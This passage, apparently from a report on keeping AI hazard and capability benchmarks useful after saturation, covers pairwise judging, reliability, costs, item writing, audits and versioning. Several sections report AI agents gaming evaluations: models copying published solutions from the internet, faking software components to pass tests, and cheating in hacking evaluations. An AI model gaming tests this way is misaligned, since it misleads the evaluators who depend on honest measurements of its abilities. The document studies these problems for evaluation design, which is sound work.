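Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 75 of 100 judgments, the reference model's ability is 1.0, and the sensitivity is 1. The logarithm of 76/26 is 1.07, so the new model's estimated ability is 2.07. The researchers average these estimates over all reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge's choices follow ability closely.

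*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports that, for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only scores, a 5.3-fold reduction. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 units of ability instead of 1.2, on a scale where the study's hacking estimates run from −1.19 for the weakest model to 2.12 for the strongest. Neither having the judge rate one transcript at a time nor predicting ability from features such as length clearly beat the baseline once the researchers allowed for uncertainty.

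The 5.3 figure probably overstates what a maintainer would gain. Full marks don't distinguish between models, so the baseline assigns every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. Models keep improving, so this guess is usually too low. Extending the recent trend would be a more demanding comparison, but the researchers did not include it. When they analysed the errors with a statistical model that allows for differences between subjects, pairwise judging had 0.42 times the baseline's error (range 0.20 to 0.93), about a 2.4-fold reduction.

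Their definition also counts a test as saturated when weaker models could still fail some of the items. When they kept only items that every model had solved, the error on hacking rose from 0.19 to 0.40 times the baseline's. Strong and weak solutions seem to differ most visibly on the items that weaker models fail. If every recent model solves the whole test, its maintainer should therefore expect an error closer to 0.40 times the baseline's.

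In hacking, the last third of the transcript was the most useful. Removing it raised the squared error by 0.43, while removing the middle third raised it by 0.16. When the judge saw only one third, it beat the baseline only with the last third. An evaluator who has to shorten long hacking transcripts should cut the beginning first. Removing the tool records raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79, about as much as removing the reasoning, which raised it to 0.75. Removing the model's messages made no significant difference.

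Pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year's models, and about $6 of judging was enough to beat the baseline in coding and hacking. But the judge's reasons can be shallow. In one published physics example, it preferred the answer with the longer derivation and missed an error in it. A developer could perhaps change a model's estimated ability just by training it to explain more or less. In hazard tests, a judge with safeguards may also refuse to read a working attack, and using a judge hosted by another company would mean sending that company hazardous material.

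### The first reasoning models

Pairwise judging failed badly in early 2025, when developers began releasing many reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for the three new non-reasoning models but 6.20 for the five reasoning models, which the judge underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With a discrimination of 1, a model 2.5 units above an item's difficulty has a 92% chance of solving it, but an estimate 2.5 units too low would put that chance at 50%.

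Hiding the reasoning text cut the error only to 3.37, so transcript length was only part of the problem. The judge had learned its sensitivity from models that worked differently. Underestimating capability is the worse error for a hazard test, because it would make a dangerous model look ordinary.

The researchers could not repeat this check for hacking because too few earlier models had results on those benchmarks. Their good hacking results come from two later six-month periods, after the change. The method may therefore be least reliable just after developers find a new way of training models, when a maintainer most needs it.

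The reference models also have to be recent. In science, the error for early 2026 models was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year, 0.47 with references from a year before and 10.39 with references from 2023. The researchers could estimate the reference models' abilities only because those models still failed some items. If the strongest references had solved every item, the judge's choices could not have been calibrated against them. Pairwise judging can therefore keep a test useful for perhaps one more generation of models, but the suite still needs harder items.

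### Closed models and hidden reasoning

Companies with closed models usually don't let outsiders see the models' full reasoning. The table shows how much seeing it matters by comparing results from the researchers' test with and without the reasoning, on a smaller sample of items. Lower numbers are better.

| Subject | Score-only baseline | Pairwise judging | Pairwise judging, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
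| Coding | 2.14 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Hacking | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.94 |

In coding, the judge did well even without the reasoning. The researchers tested closed models only in coding. They tried six, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with the reasoning hidden for every model, and pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. In hacking, the judge's error without the reasoning was about half the baseline's, which is still useful but far from the headline figure.

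On science questions, including biology, pairwise judging without the reasoning did worse than the baseline. Over 90% of a science transcript is reasoning, so the judge has little to read without it. Written tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test are more like these questions than like coding tasks, so outside evaluators probably can't use the method on closed models' answers to them. Developers have their own models' reasoning and could run the analysis themselves. An institute would need the developer to share that reasoning, or would have to trust the developer's estimate.

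### Reliability over repeated runs

An evaluator can measure how often a model solves an item as well as whether it can. Suppose one model has a 98% chance of solving each item on each try and another has a 90% chance. If each model gets five tries at an item and one success is enough, both score almost 100%. On a single try they score 98% and 90%. If an item counts only when all five tries succeed, they score about 90% and 59%. An evaluator who has stored every attempt can rescore an old test this way without writing new items.

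The METR time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, depends heavily on the reliability required. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability, which is at the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure. A commentator put the same model at under four hours for 80% reliability and under five minutes for 99%. The AI critic Gary Marcus argued that evaluators reach the limit of what they can measure only because they accept so many failures.

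The blogger thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, replies that the results at 95% reliability are an artifact of METR's choice of tasks, because models struggle with some of them, even short ones. If models failed 6% of the tasks at every length because those tasks were broken or odd, no model could reach 95% at any length. Results at a very strict reliability threshold may therefore reflect a few odd tasks. A test can also saturate at a less strict threshold. AISI estimates the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models would succeed too often for the institute to calculate that length reliably.

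How much reliability matters for safety depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. thezvi argues that if a model can do a task at all, people can probably make it reliable by building software around it, provided they can check the result. Hackers usually can check, since they either get in or don't. If an attempt costs $100, raising the success rate from 30% to 60% cuts the expected cost of a success from $333 to $167, a saving that would matter to few attackers. Reliability matters more if a failed attempt alerts defenders or wastes weeks of laboratory work.

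Reliability also saturates, as it did on Zero Energy. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs 299 successes in a row. At $168 a run, that would cost about $50,000 on this range. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable. It can save money on items with clear results, but measuring a very small failure rate is still expensive.

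### Time, tokens and money

On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, about 2.8 times as long and 2.6 times as much. But these figures depend on more than ability, and each model's runs varied widely. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, less than a third of the median, so comparing one run of each model could be very misleading.

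Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI calculated the costs from OpenAI's public prices, so a price cut would lower the cost per solve without any change in ability. Both models cost between $10 and $11 per hour, which suggests that most of the saving came from shorter runs. The shorter runs could reflect better choices by the model or just faster computers. Counting tokens avoids both problems, but developers divide text into tokens differently, so it works best for comparing models from the same developer.

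Prices vary so much between developers that they can hide differences in ability. For 100 million tokens on a cyber range, AISI paid about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Yet V4-Pro did not get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker than Opus 4.5. AISI warns that its figures for open-weight models use advertised prices, and that it ran the models through other providers. Comparing only tasks that both models always solve also leaves out the harder tasks, where a stronger model's advantage would be clearest.

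Shortcuts can also make a model look efficient, since a model that gets around the task may finish faster than one that does it properly. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so evaluators should check the transcripts before comparing times. The router mistake in Zero Energy probably shortened the runs too, so the same model may take longer on the corrected version.

Cost is still worth recording because it directly affects risk. Far more people can afford an attack that costs $168 in computing than one that needs a team of specialists for weeks. The evaluator should use the price an attacker would pay when assessing risk, but tokens are a better measure for comparing ability.

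### Replacing a test

None of these measures covers tasks harder than those in the test. To cover them, the maintainer needs a replacement, such as the version of ExploitBench that OpenAI rebuilt from recent flaws. El Filali and Bedar recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test. They also report advice from Ofir Press, who helped create the software-engineering test SWE-bench. He says a test is already useless if the best model starts at 80%.

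A test with a low starting score can still saturate quickly, though. Zero Energy started at zero and was saturated one OpenAI model later, while FrontierCyber started higher and still has room, probably because its challenges vary much more in difficulty. A replacement probably needs both a low first score and many items that span a wide range of difficulty.

### Dropping a test without a successor

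A maintainer could also decide that a full test needs no replacement. A measurement is worth making only if some result would change a decision. Developers used the Virology Capabilities Test to check whether models could troubleshoot virology experiments as well as specialists, and the models can. A harder set of virology questions would probably give the same answer about the next model, and the developer would already have the relevant precautions in place.

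On this view, the money should go to questions that remain open. One is whether models help real people. The large laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices from models that already scored well on written tests, so another high score would do little to settle the question. Another is how well safeguards work. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around Astra's hacking safeguards, the model still failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. Once a model has a dangerous ability, lowering that figure may reduce risk more than measuring the ability again.

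The main objection is that safety frameworks have more than one level of harm. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, so the ability was established at that level. The next level, Critical, is much more demanding. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level, and it now classifies both Astra models as Critical.

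Cybench could not have helped OpenAI decide how to classify Astra, because weaker models already had full marks on it. FrontierCyber could help, at least in part, because Irregular used it to show that Astra still failed on the most hardened targets. OpenAI chose the higher classification anyway, so the test did not settle the matter. But without tests like FrontierCyber, a company could only say that it can't rule out the next level for any later model. It might then heavily restrict all its models, or stop taking the warning seriously.

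Human trials are also too slow to rely on alone, since the laboratory trial's results took six months to arrive. Their organisers may also need written tests to choose which models to include. Developers need to know how dangerous a model is to decide whether an 8.5% safeguard failure rate is acceptable. Measured ability matters even more for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

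Dropping a full test makes the most sense when the next level of harm depends on a different ability. A harder set of WMDP-style multiple-choice questions would add little, since the next level probably doesn't depend on knowing more facts. The money would be better spent on tasks such as planning weeks of laboratory work or inventing a new method, and on trials that check whether a model's success on these tasks carries over to the people it helps. In hacking, the next level requires more of the same ability against better-protected targets, so a maintainer who drops a full test needs to replace it with a harder one.

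## Writing, checking and protecting new items

A maintainer who replaces a full test, or adds harder items to one, has seven steps to take:

1. Decide which dangerous ability the suite measures poorly.
2. Commission specialists to write items that test it.
3. Try the drafts on current models.
4. Have other specialists answer the items without seeing the key.
5. Collect an expert baseline.
6. Divide the items into a public set, a held-out set and a reserve.
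7. Set a date for the next rotation, when new items replace old ones.

Most of the evidence on faults in test items comes from software-engineering tests, because their items are public and several groups have audited them. Few people are allowed to see the items of a hazard test, so its maintainer has to find the same faults with less help.

### Choosing an ability and briefing the writers

Item statistics show which parts of a test are saturated, but not which steps of an attack have no test. Liu and colleagues recommend tasks that match the steps on a path to causing harm, so that the scores together indicate whether a model could complete the path. A maintainer can list the steps and note for each whether the suite has no test, a saturated test or a test with headroom. ABC-Bench covers three steps, and the team also lists buying materials and analysing data as abilities worth testing.

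Several tests can also miss the same capabilities. Liu and colleagues think the main limitation of ABC-Bench is that a model can do most of it by writing code. A fourth task of the same kind would add little coverage.

Writers need rules about what counts as a good item. *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of decisions in the chemistry laboratory, includes its instructions to writers. Each question must require one clearly defined judgement, and the image, instrument reading or background supplied must contain the evidence for it. Questions may not test textbook knowledge detached from an experiment. Another expert then reviews each draft, the writer revises it, and a third party settles any remaining disagreement. A hazard test also needs a rule on what writers must not write down.

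### How far ahead to aim

New tests sometimes leave little room for higher scores when they are released. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems. GPT-6.2 Astra already earned 84.5% of the marks, and two other recent models were within 2.5 points of it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from the company Scale AI and a US government centre for AI standards. The best models scored about 67% at its release.

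Ofir Press suggests going much further the other way. El Filali and Bedar report his idea of writing questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. A simple calculation shows how long such a margin might last. Suppose that the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4 months, and that a new version takes 5 months to build. If its tasks are m times as long as the best model can handle when work begins, then

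months of use after release = 4 × log₂(m) − 5

Models catch up with a test designed 10 times beyond today's best after 13.3 months, which is 8.3 months after release. If the test is designed only 3 times beyond, they catch up after 6.3 months, which is 1.3 months after release. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of progress. The fastest rate combines AISI's estimate of 4.7 months with its finding that the recent trend is about 60% steeper when models get a large token budget.

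| Length of tasks, compared with today's best | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.7 months of use | 1.3 | none: full before release |
| 10 times | 21.6 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| 30 times | 34.3 | 14.6 | 9.4 |

In the four-month case, doubling the length of the tasks gives four more months, and cutting a month from the building time gives one. Longer tasks usually take longer to build and check, which reduces the gain. By the same calculation, a tenfold margin means work on the next version has to begin about 3.3 months after the current version is released. With a threefold margin, it has to begin 3.7 months before the current version is released, so two teams would be building at once.

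All of these inputs are assumptions, and progress isn't this smooth. Zero Energy, for example, saturated within a single model generation. Length is also only one source of difficulty. The end date depends on what "handle" means. If it means succeeding 80% of the time, the test is nearly saturated by then, but if it means 50%, the test is at its most informative.

Scores on two public tests give a rough idea of how long a test lasts. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, reports that the best single-model score on CyberGym rose from 17.9% in June 2025 to 83.1% ten months later. Both tests therefore lasted less than a year from when models scored near 20%.

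### Ways to make items harder

The most direct way to add difficulty is to ask about rarer knowledge. This needs little new software but a lot of specialists' time, since a question that only a handful of people can answer needs one of them to write it and another to check it. Recent findings are one source of rare knowledge. Scale AI's *SciPredict* tests whether models can predict the results of real experiments, all from papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. The cutoff date protects the items only from models trained on older data.

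Free-form answers also make a test harder. A maintainer can convert existing questions, as OpenAI did with ProtocolQA, so most of the extra work is in marking. Scale AI uses a judge model that marks each free-form answer against a list of points written by experts. Its questions with numerical answers need no judge, because an answer counts as correct if it falls within a range that experts set. Free-form questions are also closer to real use, since someone planning an attack has no list of options to choose from. But switching to them probably adds headroom only once. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options and 31 with open-ended answers.

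Evaluators can also make the same items harder by giving the model less help. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks and four difficulty levels, from Level 3, the easiest, to Level 0. At Level 1, where depthfirst says most companies still report their results, the model receives a description of a known flaw. Removing the description takes almost no work, and the score then measures something closer to discovering a flaw than confirming one. The same research group's later benchmark, CyberGym-E2E, has 920 tasks from 139 projects and requires a model to find a flaw, prove it exists and repair it.

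Tasks with tools take more work to create, because someone has to build the environment and write a program that scores the output. Their scores depend less on a judge's opinion and reflect whether a model can carry out work, which a written answer doesn't show. But part of the score measures skill with the particular tools, as in ABC-Bench, where experts lost marks through coding errors.

Long simulated environments such as Zero Energy are the closest to a real attack and the most expensive to build and run. Their scores are easy to explain to a decision-maker, but each environment covers only one kind of target. A maintainer who can afford two environments a year learns a lot about how models perform against those two networks, but has to guess how they would perform against others.

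A top tier that no model can solve, like FrontierCyber's Elite tier, is useful only as a warning of the next big improvement. The main expense is proving that the items can be solved. A specialist has to complete each one before release, because until a model succeeds, a broken item looks the same as a very hard one.

### Whether harder items measure danger

Harder questions may measure obscure knowledge instead of danger. An attacker needs to get a series of fairly ordinary steps right, and may never need very obscure facts. If each new version of a biology test covers rarer facts, a rising score could mean that models know more without being more useful to an attacker.

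The objection holds for some items, but rare knowledge can matter. Some facts are rare because few people have any use for them, while others are rare because practitioners pass them on in person and don't write them down. Lacking this second kind of knowledge is one of the things that stops beginners, and the Virology Capabilities Test aimed to test for it. A model that supplies such knowledge removes an obstacle, even if few people could have answered the question.

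SciPredict suggests a way to tell whether an item is hard because of the facts a model must recall or because of the reasoning. Its experts wrote down the background knowledge that helps with each question, and evaluators can run the test with or without it. If an item becomes easy once the model has the background, most of the difficulty was in recall. For a hazard test, the evaluator could then ask whether a person with internet access would find that background in an afternoon, in which case the item is a weak measure of danger.

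ABC-Bench shows that items can be hard without being obscure, since its hardest task for models requires combining known principles in a new way. Liu and colleagues tied all three of its tasks to steps on a path to harm before anyone saw the scores. If a maintainer instead starts by collecting whatever models fail, they can nearly always find a reason to call it dangerous.

No test-design rule can fully settle whether high scores on these items translate into help for a real person. That requires trials with people, and the largest laboratory trial found much less help than written tests had suggested. Harder items can show that a model has more of an ability, but the link from that ability to harm depends on the threat model.

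### Piloting drafts and checking the keys

A pilot on current models shows whether draft items are as hard as their writers think. Experts' guesses about difficulty are unreliable, as the FrontierCyber tiers showed. *ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry test, puts candidate problems through expert review, attempts by models to find weaknesses, and a trial with students. Each problem must also be solvable from its wording alone and distinguish recall from reasoning.

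Keeping only the drafts that models fail is risky, because some of those drafts are faulty. Suppose 5% of the drafts have wrong answer keys, and models always miss those. If the pilot model solves 80% of the sound items, about 21% of the items it fails are faulty. If it solves 95%, the faulty share rises to about 51%. This filter therefore keeps a larger share of faulty items as models improve. It also disadvantages the model used for filtering, whose score on the chosen items starts at zero. A pilot should therefore use models from several developers.

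Specialists therefore need to check the answer keys, and they should answer each question before seeing its key. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists each answered 600 questions blind, and at least five of the eight picked the official answer on 94.0% of them. The other 36 questions either have doubtful keys or are hard for chemists, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

Requiring most experts to agree with the answer key doesn't work for the hardest hazard tests. Virologists missed most of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, so this rule would have removed most of them. A maintainer could instead ask each checker to answer without seeing the key, then show them the key with the writer's reasons and record whether they accept it. This is a weaker test than independent agreement, because checkers who see the official answer will tend to defer to it. Where possible,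 it is better to use a key that doesn't rest on opinion, such as the result of an experiment or a program that checks the output.

### What audits of SWE-bench found

SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from an open-source program and grades its repair with hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best scores had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs.

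They found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests for 35.5% required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and the tests for 18.8% checked features the task had not asked for. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would have scored roughly 84%. The test was therefore much closer to saturation than its top score of 80.9% suggested. Three reviewers had checked each task in 2024 and missed these faults.

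OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July after auditing it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final judgement, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that were too lenient, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both counts leave out any faulty tasks that the filter missed.

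*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the full set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figure of 30% covers more kinds of fault, including tasks that accept incomplete work. The auditor reported the problem to the maintainers and got no reply.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 731 tasks after an earlier round of repairs. An AI agent first compared each task's instructions with its hidden tests and reference solution, without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. Strong agents then attempted every task in four setups, and an AI judge decided whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. This second check flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new. Some faults only show up when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

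Twenty-three engineers judged all 200 flagged tasks in 404 hours, about two hours a task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. More than half of the rejected flags were claims that the instructions gave away the solution. If the wording was at fault, the engineers corrected it, and a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the new version before it could be added. If the hidden test was at fault, they set the task aside rather than change the test to suit the instructions.

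The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. In 119 of the repaired tasks, the tests required something that the instructions left out. A last pass over the whole set found 94 of these, while the flags had led to only 25. Strong agents are therefore useful alongside a careful read-through by people, but they are a poor replacement for it.

The repairs also removed most of the apparent headroom. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Dan and colleagues picked out 51 harder tasks, on which the systems score from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these don't distinguish the top four systems.

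### Auditing items that few people may see

Some of this carries over easily to hazard tests. Hacking tasks have the same parts as SWE-bench tasks, and a second specialist can attempt one from the instructions alone. Evaluators already hold transcripts of strong models failing hazard items, and checking these for signs of faulty items takes little effort. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 12% of the tasks were discarded, so a maintainer who needs 300 sound items should commission about 340.

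OpenAI's five reviews for each of 286 tasks come to 1,430 reviews, a volume that isn't practical for a private hazard test. If a virology question takes 30 minutes to review, five reviews of 300 items would take 750 hours from a small pool of qualified people. Two reviews each would take 300 hours, plus time for a third wherever the first two disagree. A private test also gets none of the free corrections that strangers make to public tests.

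A model used as an auditor has to read the items, and one with safeguards may refuse. Sending the items to a developer's systems also exposes them. An institute could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers without exposing the items. Such models trail the frontier by several months, so they would miss some faults that only the strongest agents reveal. The institute could then use a frontier model only for the items that still look doubtful.

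Auditors also need to look for cheating, which matters more as tests involve more tools. During the first repairs to SWE-Bench Pro, the team found that one frontier model had copied published solutions from the internet on 351 tasks it appeared to solve. Once the team blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of them. Some agents also faked software components in their own workspace to pass. Dan and colleagues now cut off all network access except to the model itself and grade every solution in a fresh copy of the environment. A hazard test that gives models internet access for realism can't cut off the network, but it can still grade solutions in a fresh copy.

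### Collecting the expert baseline

Liu and colleagues required participants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, at least a year of laboratory work with DNA and two years of programming. The 34 complete attempts they used took 175 hours in total and cost about $6,800 in fees, at $200 each. Finding qualified people probably took more effort than paying them. To check that nobody used AI, the team looked at screenshots from the freelancing platform and compared the submissions with model-generated answers.

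They suggest that future studies let experts use their usual tools and give them feedback on early tasks before they start later ones. Feedback would probably have raised the scores, since some participants spent too long reading and too little time checking. A weak baseline makes models look superhuman too early, so the comparison with experts stops being informative before the test itself saturates.

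Using the blind key-check as the baseline too saves scarce experts, but it works only if the maintainer notices a bias. Dropping every item on which the checkers disagreed with the key raises their average, because they got those items wrong. If ten checkers average 30% on 100 items and the maintainer drops 20 on which they averaged 5%, their average on the other 80 is 36%, though the experts are no better. Using separate groups for the two jobs avoids this but requires finding more people.

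### Public, held-out and reserve sets

A maintainer can divide the finished items into three sets. The public set shows outsiders what kind of question the test contains, and leaves out anything hazardous. The held-out set produces the official scores. The reserve stays unused until the maintainer suspects that the held-out items have leaked or needs to replace them. Assigning items to the sets at random makes the sets about equally hard, so a later difference in scores between them is more likely to come from exposure.

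Keeping items private protects against the kind of contamination that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one of its own and two from other companies, over up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve without having seen the answers.

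Test items become harder to keep private the more they are used. Gray Swan keeps its items private so that they stay out of training data, and has run its test of biological safeguards on 54 models. Unless a model can be downloaded, the evaluator has to send every question to the developer's systems, where the developer could store it. If an evaluator runs 250 private items five times on each of 20 such models, it sends 25,000 copies of its questions to other companies. Agreements not to store the questions or train on them reduce the risk, as do shorter runs.

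Developers can also tune systems to a public set without seeing the private one. The company depthfirst, which has built its own test, argues that this has happened with CyberGym, where several companies now claim scores above 90%. depthfirst also found failures caused by the test's software or by descriptions that did not match the correct answer, so the gap between 90% and 95% may reflect fitting to the test more than skill. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that DualChem is held out because models overfit to widely distributed tests. Both companies have a commercial interest in new tests, but the bunching of scores near the top supports their concern.

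Comparing a model's scores on the held-out and reserve items can reveal a large leak but not a small one. With 250 held-out items and 100 in reserve, the gap for a model scoring around 50% would have to be about 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A leak that raised scores by five points would probably go unnoticed. Running the reserve items on a developer's systems exposes them to leaks too, so the maintainer should use them rarely and write replacements immediately.

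Keeping a test's items completely secret doesn't stop it from saturating. Akhtar and colleagues suggest rotating hidden subsets and, when designing a test, writing down the conditions for revising or retiring it. In the four-month example, a version with a tenfold margin would be rotated about eight months after release, or earlier if the top models' scores became indistinguishable. Setting both conditions in advance keeps anyone from hurrying or delaying a rotation because of one model's latest score.

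## Numbering versions and keeping the trend comparable

Once a maintainer rotates items, scores from before and after the change cannot be compared directly. The maintainer can number the versions so that readers know which scores they may compare. The maintainer can also link versions by converting scores from one version to the scale of another.

### A numbering rule

Software developers often give each release three numbers separated by dots, and a hazard suite can use the same pattern. In version 2.3.1, the 2 is the series, the 3 is the refresh and the 1 is the correction.

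The last number goes up when the maintainer corrects a mistake in an answer key, a grading program or the statistics. The models' stored answers are still valid, so the maintainer rescores them and reissues every past result.

The middle number goes up when new items replace old ones but the suite still tests the same ability under the same conditions. The maintainer links the new version to the old one, so scores from both can appear on one chart that shows the extra error from linking.

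The version's first number goes up when the suite starts to test a different ability, the conditions change, or the link is too imprecise to use. The new series then gets its own chart, and no line should connect it to the old one.

Changes to the suite are classified by what readers can do with the scores, regardless of how much work the changes took. Fixing 200 answer keys is only a correction, but replacing five items can be a break if those were the only five that the strongest models failed. Whoever approves new versions should set the maximum acceptable linking error in advance. If a gap of half a unit of ability would change a safety decision, a link with a standard error of 0.4 is too imprecise for a refresh.

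A repair is a correction if it leaves the question unchanged, because the old answers can then be regraded. If it changes the question, it is a refresh and needs new runs. Dan and colleagues give an example of each from SWE-Bench Pro V2. The old grading program could not apply its hidden tests when an agent had also edited one of the test files, which affected 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Regrading those runs with the repaired program fixes the score, so this is a correction. In another task, the tests expected an application's name without its ".app" ending, which the instructions never mentioned. After engineers added that detail, all five systems solved the task, which none had solved before. This is a refresh because the earlier answers responded to different instructions.

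In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems, according to Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. QbitAI, a technology news site, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score on the original 50 was about 5% in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026.

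Those two scores come from different versions, but a rough limit shows that most of the rise is real. If the hardest tier had the same share of errors as the whole set, and every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the best model of July 2025 should have scored about 47%, still far below 97.6%. Smaller gaps could come entirely from the corrections, so a model that scored ten points lower on the original version than another did on the corrected one might be just as good.

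A version number also needs the name of the team that made the version. Another team repaired SWE-Bench Pro at about the same time as Dan and colleagues and called its result SWE-Bench Pro Verified. That team refined 102 tasks and blocked a list of websites, a much lighter revision than V2. A report that gives a score "on SWE-Bench Pro" could mean the original, V2 or Verified.

### What to record with each version

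Two scores are comparable only if the evaluators ran the tests under the same conditions, so each version needs a record of those conditions. The table lists the main ones, with examples of how much changing each can affect scores.

| Condition | What to record | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Exact wording, files and starting position | Of 27 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had defeated every system; all the frontier systems now solve 15 |
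| Scoring | Answer key, grading program, number of tries, treatment of refusals | The repaired SWE-Bench Pro grader stopped the fault that had cost 44 runs |
| Tools | Scaffold and its version | The open-weight model Inkling solved 84.1% of V2 with one scaffold and 91.6% with another |
| Budget | Limits on tokens and time | AISI's estimate for its strongest models rose from 2 to 14 hours with a larger token budget |
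| Internet access | Off, on, or a list of allowed addresses | One model's 351 solved tasks fell to 237 with a code-sharing site blocked |
| Safeguards | Filters and refusal training, on or off | GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on a DNA-screening task without safeguards and refused it with them |
| Model | Exact snapshot, reasoning effort, date | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 |

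The maintainer can keep the first five of these conditions fixed for the whole series. Developers control the model and usually its safeguards, so the maintainer can often only record which model and safeguards they supplied.

Some test conditions affect one model more than another. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models with three scaffolds each. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling. Kimi K3 used about 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, so changing the scaffold between versions of the suite could appear to halve token use with no change in the model.

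Time limits can also affect scores. In the same tests, each task had a 50-minute limit, and 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached it. Sixty-five of those still passed because the graders marked whatever the model had written by then. If the evaluators had counted every timeout as a failure, the model would have scored about ten points lower.

Outsiders can't see the items of a private hazard test, but they can check that nobody has changed them. The maintainer publishes a hash of each item file, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. Nobody can work out the item from the code, but an auditor who later reads the item can recalculate the code and check that it matches the published one.

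Dan and colleagues advise maintainers to release all grades with each version, because new faults turn up as agents improve. METR does something similar on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its measurements side by side. The page also links to the raw data and analysis code, so readers can check a correction by redoing the calculation.

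### Anchor items

An anchor item stays unchanged in two versions of a test. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each version's items on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, so the same anchor gets a different number in each version. Its real difficulty hasn't changed, which means that the difference between the two numbers shows how the scales differ. The usual conversion takes the mean and the spread (standard deviation) of the anchors' difficulties on both scales:

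old = A × new + B

A = spread on the old scale ÷ spread on the new scale

B = mean on the old scale − A × mean on the new scale

Suppose the anchors' difficulties have a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 1.0 on the old scale, and a mean of −0.4 and a spread of 0.8 on the new one. Then A is 1.0 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and B is 0.8 + 1.25 × 0.4 = 1.3. A model with an ability of 1.6 on the new scale has 1.25 × 1.6 + 1.3 = 3.3 on the old one. The maintainer converts the difficulty of every new item the same way and divides its discrimination by 1.25, so each model's predicted chance of solving each item stays the same.

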